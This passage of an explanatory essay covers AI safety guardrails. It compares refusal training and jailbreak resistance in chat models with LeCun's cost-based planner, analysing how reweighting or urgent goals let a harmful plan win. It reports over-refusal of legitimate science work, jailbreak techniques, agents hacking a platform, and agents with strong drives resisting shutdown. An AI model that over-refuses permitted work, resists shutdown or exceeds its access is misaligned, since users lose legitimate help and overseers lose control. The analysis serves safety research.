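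Zhao and colleagues also tracked needless refusals and successful attacks over ten passes through the training data. The two often fell together, and the team concluded that there is no clear trade-off between them. However, their count of needless refusals may include some correct ones. They describe the XSTest prompts as harmless, but the full test also contains prompts that a model should refuse, and the starting refusal rate of 41% is high enough to suggest that they may have included these.

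The most robust models had moved furthest from the original model, as the penalty formula would predict.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Jailbreak resistance has improved a lot in the leading models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The remaining 8.5% still matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also uses classifiers (separate programs that look for misuse) and investigates suspicious activity.

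Results from Anthropic's models are mixed on whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to single harmful requests, while its rate of needless refusals was among the lowest of any recent model. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

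Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for its most capable public models. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifier. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

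More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never switched to the older model, according to Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but scientific and technical users fared much worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long professional tasks in which the model refused about 35% of the tasks because the classifiers mislabeled science questions as biology or cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology.

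The wide margin did not stop every attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls, and that a new classifier then blocked over 99% of attempts to use it. A well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got round Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release, but Anthropic disputed this when SecurityWeek asked about it. Anthropic judged breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

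### Making the conflict rarer and abolishing it

Training can make the conflict rarer, and the number of needless refusals this causes is not fixed. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones. This is probably why GPT-5.1 and Opus 5 do well on both measures, while small models with crude training get worse on one as they improve on the other.

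To remove the conflict entirely, a model would have to refuse every harmful request, however an attacker worded it, without refusing harmless ones. None of the methods described here achieved that, even on the prompts its developers chose for testing. Even a perfect score would not prove that the conflict was gone, because attackers can write prompts that nobody has tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

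Part of the conflict would remain even in a model that understood every prompt perfectly. A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could send the same question about setting off a charge. A full answer helps both, and an answer without the figures fails the technician. Better training can't resolve this, because the prompt doesn't show which of them sent it.

Developers can get that information in other ways, such as checking who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead of the more tightly guarded Fable.

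## How a planner adds a fixed guardrail cost to a task cost

LeCun proposes an agent that counts predicted harm as a cost, as an alternative to training a model to refuse. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the design in detail. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. LeCun has since described simpler versions in talks.

### One planning episode

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of hot tea to a table while a child plays nearby. In LeCun's design, it would go through these steps:

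1. The perception module turns the camera images into a list of numbers representing the present state, including the positions of the cup, the table and the child.
2. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions, such as twenty small arm movements.
3. The world model predicts the state after each movement.
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the agent adds these numbers up over the whole sequence.
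5. The planner changes the sequence to lower the total, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The robot carries out the first movement, or the first few, then looks again and starts a new episode.
7. The short-term memory keeps the states and their costs for later training.

The cup-moving robot in *LaLa-World* improves its plans by drawing random sequences of movements and keeping the best. LeCun prefers to use gradients where possible. He assumes that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any movement would raise or lower the total cost. If moving the arm slightly to the left at the seventh movement would reduce that cost, the planner makes the change. It can adjust all twenty movements at once.

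Adding a guardrail cost to a task cost works best when the guardrail cost changes smoothly. If it rises gradually as a cup of tea approaches a child, the planner can use the slope to work out which way to move the cup. There is no slope to follow on either side of a sudden jump, such as from zero to a million at some exact distance. LeCun suggests other search methods for such cases, but designers still have a practical reason to make guardrail costs gradual.

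The agent adds up these costs before it acts. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on the proposal, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where an agent usually has to act to find out what an action costs. LeCun's robot has its cost function in advance and can apply it to predicted outcomes, so it can assign a high cost to scalding someone without ever having done it.

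### The cost equations

LeCun calls the output of the cost module "energy" and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort. For a state s, the total cost C is the sum of an intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable cost, TC:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each of these is a weighted sum of the outputs of smaller submodules:

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + … + uₖ × ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + … + vₗ × TCₗ(s)

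The designers hard-wire the intrinsic submodules. For a robot, LeCun suggests submodules that penalise excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, a low battery and human pain. Meta AI's summary of the design adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", which are the closest match to a guardrail. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise drift in a bad direction.

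The trainable submodules make up the critic. It lets the agent pursue a particular subgoal, so much of what a user asks for would enter the sum here. It also estimates intrinsic costs that lie further ahead than the world model has predicted. For example, the robot might leave the tea at the edge of the table, and the child might pull it down ten minutes later. If the plan covers only the next ten seconds, the fixed harm function is not applied to the accident, and the agent depends on the critic's learned estimate to anticipate it. According to the 2023 lecture notes, changes in the critic also represent the influence of culture, norms and other people, so much of what we call manners would be trainable too.

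LeCun uses costs instead of a rule for each situation, such as stopping whenever a person comes within a metre, because unexpected conditions can make such a rule useless or harmful. An agent with an objective can look for a new way to meet it when conditions change. The designer also has less to write, though the costs are hard to specify. Byrnes (2023) objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make the agent safe.

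### A fixed function with an adjustable weight

The submodules in the intrinsic cost are immutable, but their weights can change. LeCun gives control of both the u's and the v's to the configurator, the module that prepares the others for each task, so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

Suppose one intrinsic submodule measures the danger of hot liquid near a face, and it gives 8 for a certain predicted state. With a weight of 1, it adds 8 to the total cost. If the configurator lowers the weight to 0.1, the submodule still gives 8 for that state but adds only 0.8 to the total. At a weight of 0, it adds nothing and no longer affects the robot's choices. An engineer who checked only the submodule's code would miss this, because the code hasn't changed.

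Fixing the u's would not be enough to keep a guardrail's influence constant, because that influence depends on the guardrail's weight relative to all the others. Multiplying every weight in the sum by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the plans. So if the configurator multiplies all the other weights by ten and leaves the hot-liquid weight at 1, the planner makes the same choices as if the configurator had cut that one weight to a tenth. LeCun's list of possible intrinsic costs includes built-in drives such as curiosity and hunger for energy, so the planner would weigh a guardrail against those as well as against the user's task.

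LeCun was aware of some of this danger. He writes that simple reweighting may suit the intrinsic cost, because more complex changes could make it hard to control the agent's basic drives, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would keep the more flexible methods for the critic. But reweighting alone can switch off a guardrail, and the paper sets no minimum for the weights.

It is unclear how the configurator would choose the weights. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. It takes input from all the other modules and adjusts them to suit the task, which a user normally supplies. A designer could reserve some weights for guardrails, prevent the configurator from changing them, and cap the rest. This would require a modest change to the architecture, and someone would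 still have to choose the guardrail weights and the caps.

### Guardrails along the whole path

The version in LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture separates the task cost more clearly from the guardrail costs, which it describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent applies the guardrail costs to every state it predicts along the way, and the task cost only to the last one. With λ for the guardrail weight and T for the number of predicted steps, the total is

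task cost(state T) + λ × [guardrail cost(state 1) + … + guardrail cost(state T)]

A near miss at the fifth of twenty steps therefore adds to the total, even if the tea ends up exactly where it should.

LeCun's slides show the costs without the weight λ, but the scale of each function still determines how much it contributes to the total. If the designer makes the guardrail function return 8 for a near miss instead of 80, they have in effect chosen a lower weight. The slides also keep the configurator but don't specify whether it can still adjust the guardrails' share of the total.

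The guardrail's weight also depends on how many steps the robot predicts. If the tea spends one second near the child, a robot that predicts ten states per second counts the guardrail cost ten times, and one that predicts twenty counts it twenty times. Both count the task cost once. An engineer who doubles the prediction rate to make the arm move more smoothly therefore roughly doubles the guardrail weight, unless they also rescale the sum.

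LeCun wants guardrails at every level of planning. For a trip from New York University to Paris, a high-level plan might be to get to the airport and catch a plane, while lower levels would work out how to leave the office and find a taxi. The higher levels predict further ahead but leave out detail. The planner would therefore need a guardrail at the top to penalize a bad outcome hours away, and one at the bottom to account for a cyclist beside the taxi door.

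### The claim that the agent cannot escape

In *EP20* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun claimed that a system of this kind "cannot escape" its guardrails. He was answering a well-known worry about a robot sent to fetch coffee. If the robot's only objective is to get the coffee, it has no reason to avoid hurting a person standing in its way. LeCun replied that the designer can add a guardrail against hurting people.

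This is a good answer to the usual version of the story, because the robot in it has only a task cost. It also shows why LeCun finds the worry a bit silly, since any sensible engineer would think of people getting in the way. But "cannot escape" could mean two things.

It could mean that the robot always has to count the guardrail cost, which follows from the design if the weight is above zero and every action comes from the search. The robot can still choose a plan that breaks the guardrail if that plan has the lowest total cost.

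The stronger meaning is that the robot will never carry out a plan that breaks the guardrail. This requires a hard constraint, which excludes any such plan whatever its task cost. A robot with a hard constraint against hitting people would wait beside the coffee machine all afternoon if necessary, whereas a robot with an ordinary cost would wait only while the harm outweighed the delay.

LeCun uses the language of both minimization and constraint satisfaction. In the 2022 paper, he describes reasoning as "constraint satisfaction (or energy minimization)", as if they were the same. In the 2024 lecture, he describes an agent that "minimizes the objectives" on one slide and systems that "must satisfy objectives" on a later one. The two are equivalent if breaking a limit has an infinite cost, or if some plan meets every objective perfectly. They differ when every way of finishing the task has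 some guardrail cost, which is also when a guardrail is most needed.

The same lecture compares designing objectives to making laws, which LeCun points out people have long done for "superhuman entities". The comparison is fair but has the same ambiguity, since some laws impose fines that a company can decide are worth paying, while others let a regulator shut down the factory.

### LeCun's position in late 2026

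In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October, he told a meeting in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from agents, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

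A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever it is trying to do, while a guardrail cost affects what the agent chooses to do. We would therefore learn little about whether guardrail costs work by fixing the sandboxes. LeCun also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is very close to the coffee robot's problem.

AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is building world models. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero found, in a study posted on 29 October 2026, that a small, well-trained model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Better representations should help a planner predict what its actions will do, including the harm they might cause, but the study tested the world model, not the guardrails.

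To test the guardrails, researchers would have to give a planner goals whose easiest route does harm and count how often it takes that route at different weights. The experiments in the 2024 lecture were mostly about recognising images and actions in video. In the 2026 conversation with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes planning towards a target state but does not mention guardrails. His argument for guardrails in the paper and the talks is based on the system's structure, and it is only as strong as its assumptions about weights and predictions.

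### Which jailbreaks stop working

A planner that chooses every action by search compares the total costs of plans instead of continuing the user's text. Several jailbreaks that work on language models, such as asking the model to adopt a persona, therefore can't directly affect which plan the planner chooses.

A forced opening fails for a similar reason. The planner scores each candidate plan from beginning to end before the robot moves, then plans again from the new state after the first movement. It has no built-in tendency to continue an earlier plan, although a bad first movement could leave it with worse options.

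Telling the robot not to refuse would also do little to help the attacker. A planner refuses by choosing a plan that does little or nothing, such as keeping hold of the cup. That plan remains a candidate even if the user forbids apologies.

Writing a request in Base64 does not lower the guardrail cost, because the harm function takes the predicted outcome as its input, and an outcome such as a scald is the same however the request is encoded. The planner's total cost also does not include a reference model that a prompt could make more likely to comply.

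A separate guardrail function also has practical advantages. Engineers can give it recorded or invented outcomes and check its scores without running the rest of the agent. They can also raise its weight without having to retrain a whole network and check what else changed. They can't do either with a chat model's tendency to refuse.

This assumes that the user's words affect only the goal. If they can also change the weights, a persona might work by causing the configurator to treat the task as an emergency or a game. Dialogue systems may have another weakness. In 2024 LeCun listed work on systems that plan an answer in an abstract form and then use a language model to put it into words. If that language model also sees the user's prompt, a role-play could affect how much the final text reveals, even though the planner chose a harmless answer. Giving the language model only the planned answer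 would prevent this.

The guardrails are immutable only for someone who uses the agent as built. LeCun wants the main AI systems to be open source, with shared guardrails, so a person who runs their own copy could presumably edit or delete the harm function. His answer to bad people with powerful AI is that the "Good Guys' AI police" will defeat it, which relies on other AI systems for protection rather than on a guardrail that the agent can't escape.

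### Acting without the search

LeCun's design also includes a reactive policy, a network that goes straight from the present state to an action without a search. He adds it because planning is slow, since the agent has to run its world model many times for each decision, and because the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. He compares the reactive policy to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and planning to his slow "System 2".

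To train the policy, the agent first plans as usual and records the best action it finds for each state. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to bring its actions closer to the planner's. After enough training, the robot can carry tea across the kitchen without planning ahead. It can also run several such policies at once.

When the policy acts, it chooses the action without the world model or the cost module. The cost module still scores the current state, but the agent only stores that score for later training. The guardrail cost influences the policy only through the examples the planner gave it.

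A problem from safety training recurs here. If the robot learned its route from a planner in an empty kitchen, its examples never show it steering around anyone. When a child walks in, the policy might slow down, or it might take the usual route. Taking the usual route would be mismatched generalization, because the robot's skill extends to situations where it never learned to be careful. The planner could have found the safer route, but the robot didn't use the planner.

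LeCun mentions a safer use for the policy, suggesting a first plan for the planner to improve, so that the final plan has to go through the cost module. But if the suggestion is bad, a search that makes small changes to it may end at a slightly better version and miss a much safer route on the other side of the room. A designer could also make the robot predict and score the result of each reflex before moving. Predicting one step takes far less computation than a full search, but it would catch only harm that shows up in the next state.

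## When a harmful plan gets the best score

A planner that searches before every action can still choose a harmful plan, and a little algebra gives the exact condition. Suppose it compares a harmful plan H with a safe plan S. It prefers H when H has the lower total:

task cost(H) + λ × guardrail cost(H) < task cost(S) + λ × guardrail cost(S)

Rearranging gives

task cost(S) − task cost(H) > λ × [guardrail cost(H) − guardrail cost(S)]

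The left side is the task cost that the harmful plan saves. The right side is its extra guardrail cost, multiplied by the guardrail weight λ. The weight sets how much saved task cost offsets each extra unit of harm. With λ = 10, the planner chooses a plan with one more unit of harm if it saves more than ten units of task cost.

### The coffee robot's choice

Suppose λ is 10 and someone is standing in front of the coffee machine. The robot can wait for them to leave or push past them.

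| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total | Total if the task matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Push past | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |

Pushing reduces the task cost by 2, but the extra harm adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the guardrail cost, so the robot waits. If the user makes the coffee three times as important, both task costs triple. Pushing now reduces the task cost by 6, which is more than 5, so the robot pushes. The guardrail function gave the push a score of 0.5 both times, and λ stayed at 10. The robot switches to pushing when the task becomes more than 2.5 times as important, because 2.5 × 2 = 5.

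Multiplying the task cost by any positive number k has the same effect as dividing λ by k:

k × task cost + λ × guardrail cost = k × [task cost + (λ/k) × guardrail cost]

The k outside the brackets doesn't change how the plans rank, so tripling the importance of the coffee has the same effect on the ranking as cutting λ from 10 to about 3.3.

An engineer could make this change by accident. If the task costs in the table are minutes of delay and someone rewrites the code to use seconds, waiting costs 180 and pushing costs 60 + 5 = 65.

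### How a goal tips the balance

An urgent goal is the simplest way for a harmful plan to get the best score, and sometimes that plan is the right one. If the robot is carrying an adrenaline injector to someone who can't breathe, most of us would want it to push past a bystander. But the planner only has a number for how much the task matters, and that number is the same whether the emergency is real or the user made it up.

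Even without any urgency, a harmful plan can get the best score if only harmful plans reach the goal. Suppose the user asks for the particular cup that a colleague is drinking from. Every harmless plan ends without the cup, so it has the task cost of complete failure, say 20. Snatching the cup has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 0.5, for a weighted total of 6. Because 6 is lower than 20, the robot snatches the cup, even though the user did not change the weights.

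The penalty for failure depends on the formula for the task cost. If the formula is a squared distance, as it is for the cup-moving robot in *LaLa-World*, missing a goal that is twice as far away carries four times the penalty. An ambitious goal can therefore have the same effect as an urgent one.

Finally, the benefit of a harmful act may build up over a long time while the harm is brief. Suppose a desk in the corridor slows the robot down and adds 0.1 to the task cost of each delivery. The robot could shove the desk aside while its owner is sitting there, which would bruise him, at a guardrail cost of 0.5. With λ = 10, the shove adds 5 to the plan's total cost. Moving the desk saves only 4 over a plan of 40 deliveries, so the robot goes round it, but over a plan of 60 it saves 6, so the robot shoves the desk aside.

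The version of the design in LeCun's 2024 lecture partly avoids this because it applies the task cost only to the last predicted state. The savings from each delivery then don't add up, unless the goal is itself a total, such as serving as many cups as possible by the end of the month. The guardrail cost still adds up across states, so the result also depends on what the guardrail function measures. If it measures contact force, it adds cost only during the shove. If it measures injury, it adds cost until the bruise heals, and a longer plan includes more of the harm as well as more of the benefit.

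A guardrail also has to compete with the agent's built-in drives, such as hunger and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that nothing in LeCun's 2022 paper ensures that the prosocial drives would outweigh the others. An agent with almost any strong drive has a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. Byrnes compares an agent with this mix of drives to ordinary people, who act sometimes on kind motives and sometimes on selfish ones.

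Byrnes argues that leaving out the troublesome drives may not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same reasons to seek control. I think the inequality supports a narrow version of this argument. A guardrail prevents the harmful plan from getting the best score only when its weighted cost is larger than the plan's combined saving on everything else, and LeCun gives no numbers that would guarantee this. The guardrail's cost may still be large enough, and a designer could try to guarantee that it is by limiting how much a plan can save on the other terms.

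### Putting a ceiling on the task cost

Suppose the task cost always lies between 0 and 1. A harmful plan can then lower the task cost by at most 1, however urgent the task. If a harmless plan exists, the planner will prefer it to any plan whose guardrail cost times λ is more than 1. Any λ above 2 therefore makes the planner reject every plan with a guardrail cost of 0.5 or more, including the push at the coffee machine, when a harmless plan is available.

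One way to limit task costs is to replace each cost c with c/(1 + c), which is always below 1. Waiting then costs 0.75 instead of 3, and pushing costs 0.5 instead of 1. If the user triples the original costs, these become 0.9 and 0.75. The saving from pushing falls from 0.25 to 0.15, so the extra urgency makes pushing less attractive.

The ceiling on task cost has to apply to the whole plan, after any adjustment for urgency. If the designer limits the cost to 1 and the configurator then multiplies it by 50, a harmful plan can reduce the task cost by up to 50. Limiting each step separately has a similar flaw, because the possible reduction grows with the number of steps. The ceiling must also cover the combined cost from all competing drives, since ten drives with a limit of 1 each could together allow a reduction of 10.

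Even with a well-placed ceiling, the planner can choose plans that do small harms. With λ = 10, it can accept a guardrail cost below 0.1 if the plan saves enough task cost. If jostling someone has a guardrail cost of 0.05, the robot will do it whenever that saves more than 0.5 of task cost. The robot scores each errand separately, so jostling someone on 20 errands a day would add up to a guardrail cost of 1, twice that of the push.

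According to LeCun's slides, the agent can plan for either the average case or the worst case. If it plans for the average case, a small chance of a serious accident can count as a small harm. For example, a 5% chance of an accident with a guardrail cost of 1 counts as 0.05. With λ = 10, the planner could accept a risk of almost one in ten to finish an errand. Keeping that risk below one in a million would require a λ of at least a million, or a guardrail function that gives serious accidents much higher scores.

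People who write such functions can set the penalties badly wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and looked for each one's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and not driving score equally. Even under the most cautious function, driving scored at least as well as not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. They also found that researchers commonly adjusted reward functions by trial and error to improve the trained agent's performance. A penalty chosen that way may produce decent driving in a simulator without reflecting how bad a crash is.

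The ceiling also makes the planner worse at comparing failures in ordinary tasks. Under the formula c/(1 + c), costs of 99 and 199 become 0.990 and 0.995, so the planner treats the two failures as nearly equal even though one is twice as bad. The guarantee also assumes that a harmless plan exists. A self-driving car on a motorway may not have one, since even stopping is dangerous. In that case, the ceiling limits only how much more harm the planner will accept than the safest plan would cause.

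### The price of a very large weight

If a higher weight makes the robot safer, why not set λ to a billion?

Suppose the task cost is 6 if the robot leaves the user without coffee and 3 if it waits and then fetches the coffee. Crossing the room carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping into someone, which has a guardrail cost of 0.5, so the average guardrail cost is 0.0005. With λ = 10, this adds 0.005 to the total. With λ = 6,000, it adds 3, which makes fetching the coffee no better than standing still, and at any higher weight the robot never moves.

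In this example, the robot pushes people if the weight λ is below 4 and stops working if it is above 6,000. Both limits rise in proportion to the importance of the task, so one fixed weight can work for goals whose importance varies by a factor of up to 1,500. But if one crossing in ten led to a bump, the robot would stop working at λ = 60, and the factor would fall to 15. A fixed weight is therefore much easier to choose when ordinary work is almost harmless.

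Planning for the worst case narrows the range much further, because the possible bump then counts as 0.5 however unlikely it is. Even with λ = 10, fetching the coffee has a total cost of 3 + 5 = 8, so the robot stays where it is.

A very large weight also makes the planner oversensitive to tiny differences in risk. With λ = 10,000, it will accept a detour that adds almost a full unit of task cost to lower the average harm by 0.0001. When an agent has to learn its behaviour, large penalty weights can also make the training signal noisier and the agent overly conservative, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning.

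Sometimes no weight makes the robot choose the plan the designer wants. Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the person, with a task cost of 2.8 and a guardrail cost of 0.1, and the designer considers any harm up to 0.1 acceptable. Squeezing past is the best acceptable plan because it is slightly faster than waiting. But it has a lower total than waiting only if λ is below 2, and at those weights pushing has the lowest total. At every weight above 4, the robot waits. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that a simple mathematical problem has the same difficulty. At any weight below 1, the solution takes no account of the limit, and at any weight above 1, it is far more cautious than the limit requires.

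### How this compares with a language model

The planner's sum resembles the log-odds formula for a trained language model, which adds the reference model's log-odds of complying to the reward difference divided by β. In both, safety is one term in a sum, so an attacker can increase another term without changing the safety term. A jailbreak can raise the reference model's odds of complying, and an urgent goal raises the saving in task cost.

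The resemblance is even closer if the planner chooses at random but favours plans with low costs. LeCun's lecture includes a standard way of turning costs into probabilities, the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution. Each plan's probability is proportional to e to the power of −b times its total cost, where b is a positive constant. With two plans, this gives

log-odds of the harmful plan = b × [saving in task cost − λ × extra guardrail cost]

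If b = 1, the coffee robot's log-odds of pushing are 2 − 5 = −3, a probability of about 5%. Multiplying the task cost by 3 raises them to 6 − 5 = 1, or about 73%. LeCun's planner takes the plan with the lowest total, which is like making b extremely large, so the robot goes from never pushing to always pushing as that factor passes 2.5.

Unlike the language model's formula, the planner's sum has no term for text habits. Its terms are also explicit, so an engineer can print both costs for every plan, see that the pushing plan scored better by one point, and calculate the weight that would have reversed the result.

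Some systems combine a guardrail term with learned habits. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to imitate a teacher agent as it explored and solved tasks. The network gives each possible action a score. A second component predicts the action's immediate cost, and the system subtracts λ times that prediction from the score. For two actions, this means

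new log-odds = learned log-odds − λ × extra predicted cost

The learned log-odds play the same role here as the reference model's log-odds in a chat model. If training has made a harmful action 1,000 times as likely as a safe one, its log-odds start at about 6.9. If the harmful action's predicted cost is 1 higher than the safe action's, λ has to be above about 6.9 before the safe action becomes the more likely one. If a developer added a guardrail cost to a language model in this way, the model's text habits would still influence its actions.

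Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the average predicted cost if the agent's history stays the same. The real cost can still rise because different actions lead to different situations. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the guardrail term cut the share of episodes that went over the cost budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Their system predicts only the next step's cost. LeCun's planner scores the whole predicted path, so it should be less prone to this problem.

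### Experiments with fixed weights

The best evidence on fixed weights comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. With a fixed weight λ, the agent maximises reward − λ × cost. This is the planner's sum with the signs reversed, because the agent maximises reward where the planner minimises task cost.

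The results can be very sensitive to the weight placed on the cost. In an early experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but gave it a cost for leaving a safe area smaller than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

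In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used the same weights for six simulated robots. Each robot had to move forward while keeping its average motor torque below 25% to protect the motors. The table shows the torque and reward for four of the robots.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%, reward 1,313 | 16.6%, reward 1,012 | 16.7%, reward 957 |
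| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, reward 2,990 | 13.9%, reward −0.4 | 13.9%, reward −2.4 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, reward 94 | 32.8%, reward 17 | 2.4%, reward 12 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, reward 617 | 28.5%, reward 1,152 | 30.5%, reward 119 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 worked well for Ant, stopped HalfCheetah from doing its task, and failed to keep Swimmer or Humanoid within the limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a robot needs a larger penalty when it can earn more reward. This follows from the inequality, but their table is poor evidence for it, because Swimmer broke the limit even though it could earn far less than Ant. Swimmer also used more torque with the small penalty than with none, so some of these results probably reflect failures of learning rather than a deliberate trade-off.

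In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and repeated most runs with ten random starting points. The cost limit was 25 per episode. A method with a fixed weight of 1 stayed within this limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. A method that adjusted the weight during training did so on seven, eight and eight tasks, respectively.

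The table gives the reward first and then the cost.

| Task | Costs ignored | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past hazards, level 1 | 64.5, cost 227.7 | 26.9, cost 150.8 | 26.6, cost 17.6 |
| Run below a speed limit, level 1 | 5,376, cost 1,153 | 2,221, cost 1.0 | 2,443, cost 12.0 |
| Circle inside a boundary, level 1 | 127.0, cost 45.0 | 103.8, cost 11.9 | 89.9, cost 25.3 |
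| Walk with some legs raised, level 3 | 15.6, cost 135.9 | 17.5, cost 115.8 | 0.0, cost 1.4 |

The same weight was far too low for pushing the block, where the cost was six times the limit. It was slightly too high for running, where the agent used only 1 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed and earned 9% less reward than the agent with the adjusted weight. But in the circling task, the fixed weight did better than the adjusted one on both cost and reward, so a fixed weight can work very well when it happens to suit the task.

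The adjusted weight's perfect record at the hardest level is also less impressive because, in the walking task, the robot stayed within the limit but earned no reward. It had to keep certain legs off the ground. An excessive weight produces this kind of inaction, although the task may also have been too hard to learn safely.

Trying more weights doesn't necessarily help. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of five fixed weights on a simulated drone, with costs scaled so that anything up to 1 was acceptable. The weights produced costs of 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0, so every agent either exceeded the limit or incurred no cost at all. A method that varied the weight during training reached 0.23.

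These agents learned habits through training, whereas LeCun's planner would calculate a new plan each time. Tomilin and colleagues left agents with world models to future work. A planner with an accurate world model should avoid some of the strange failures in these tables, such as earning less reward while using more torque. But the right weight would still change from task to task, and users would keep giving the planner new tasks.

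An adjustable weight is awkward for a robot that works around people. In Kwon and colleagues' system, λ starts at zero in every new deployment and rises only after an episode goes over the cost budget. That may be fine in a simulator, but a household robot like this might have to hurt someone before its guardrail had any effect. Engineers could set the weight in simulation first, but they would have to guess which goals users will choose.

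Ramirez and colleagues argue that a weight is hard to choose because it sets a rate of exchange between two quantities, which may have different units, and doesn't state how much harm is acceptable. In one example, developers wanted to remove half the connections in a neural network and needed seven full training runs to find a weight that came close. An engineer tuning a planner may also have to try several weights, but wouldn't have to retrain a model each time.

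Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. Suppose a company requires its language model to give no unsafe answers but trains it with a fixed penalty for them. The model may end up giving a few unsafe answers to be slightly more helpful, although nobody openly agreed to that tradeoff. If a developer later lowers the penalty, the change can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept weights for preferences that can be traded off, but for strict requirements they want developers to state a limit that others can check.

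## Limits that a task cannot outbid

A designer can replace the guardrail weight with a hard constraint. The planner then discards every plan whose guardrail cost is above a threshold d, and picks the plan with the lowest task cost from the rest:

minimise task cost(plan), subject to guardrail cost(plan) ≤ d

The robot at the coffee machine could wait (task cost 3, guardrail cost 0), squeeze past the person in the way (2.8 and 0.1) or push (1 and 0.5). Its designer wanted it to squeeze past, but no weight on the guardrail cost produced that choice. Limiting the guardrail cost to 0.1 does, because the limit rules out pushing, and squeezing past is slightly faster than waiting. If the user makes the coffee a thousand times as important, every task cost rises by the same factor and the robot still squeezes past. If the user asks for the cup a colleague is drinking from, the robot won't take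 it, however high the task cost of failure.

### Penalties that work as limits

Many search methods need a single number to minimise, so engineers often turn the limit back into a penalty, this time only on the excess:

task cost + λ × max(0, guardrail cost − d)

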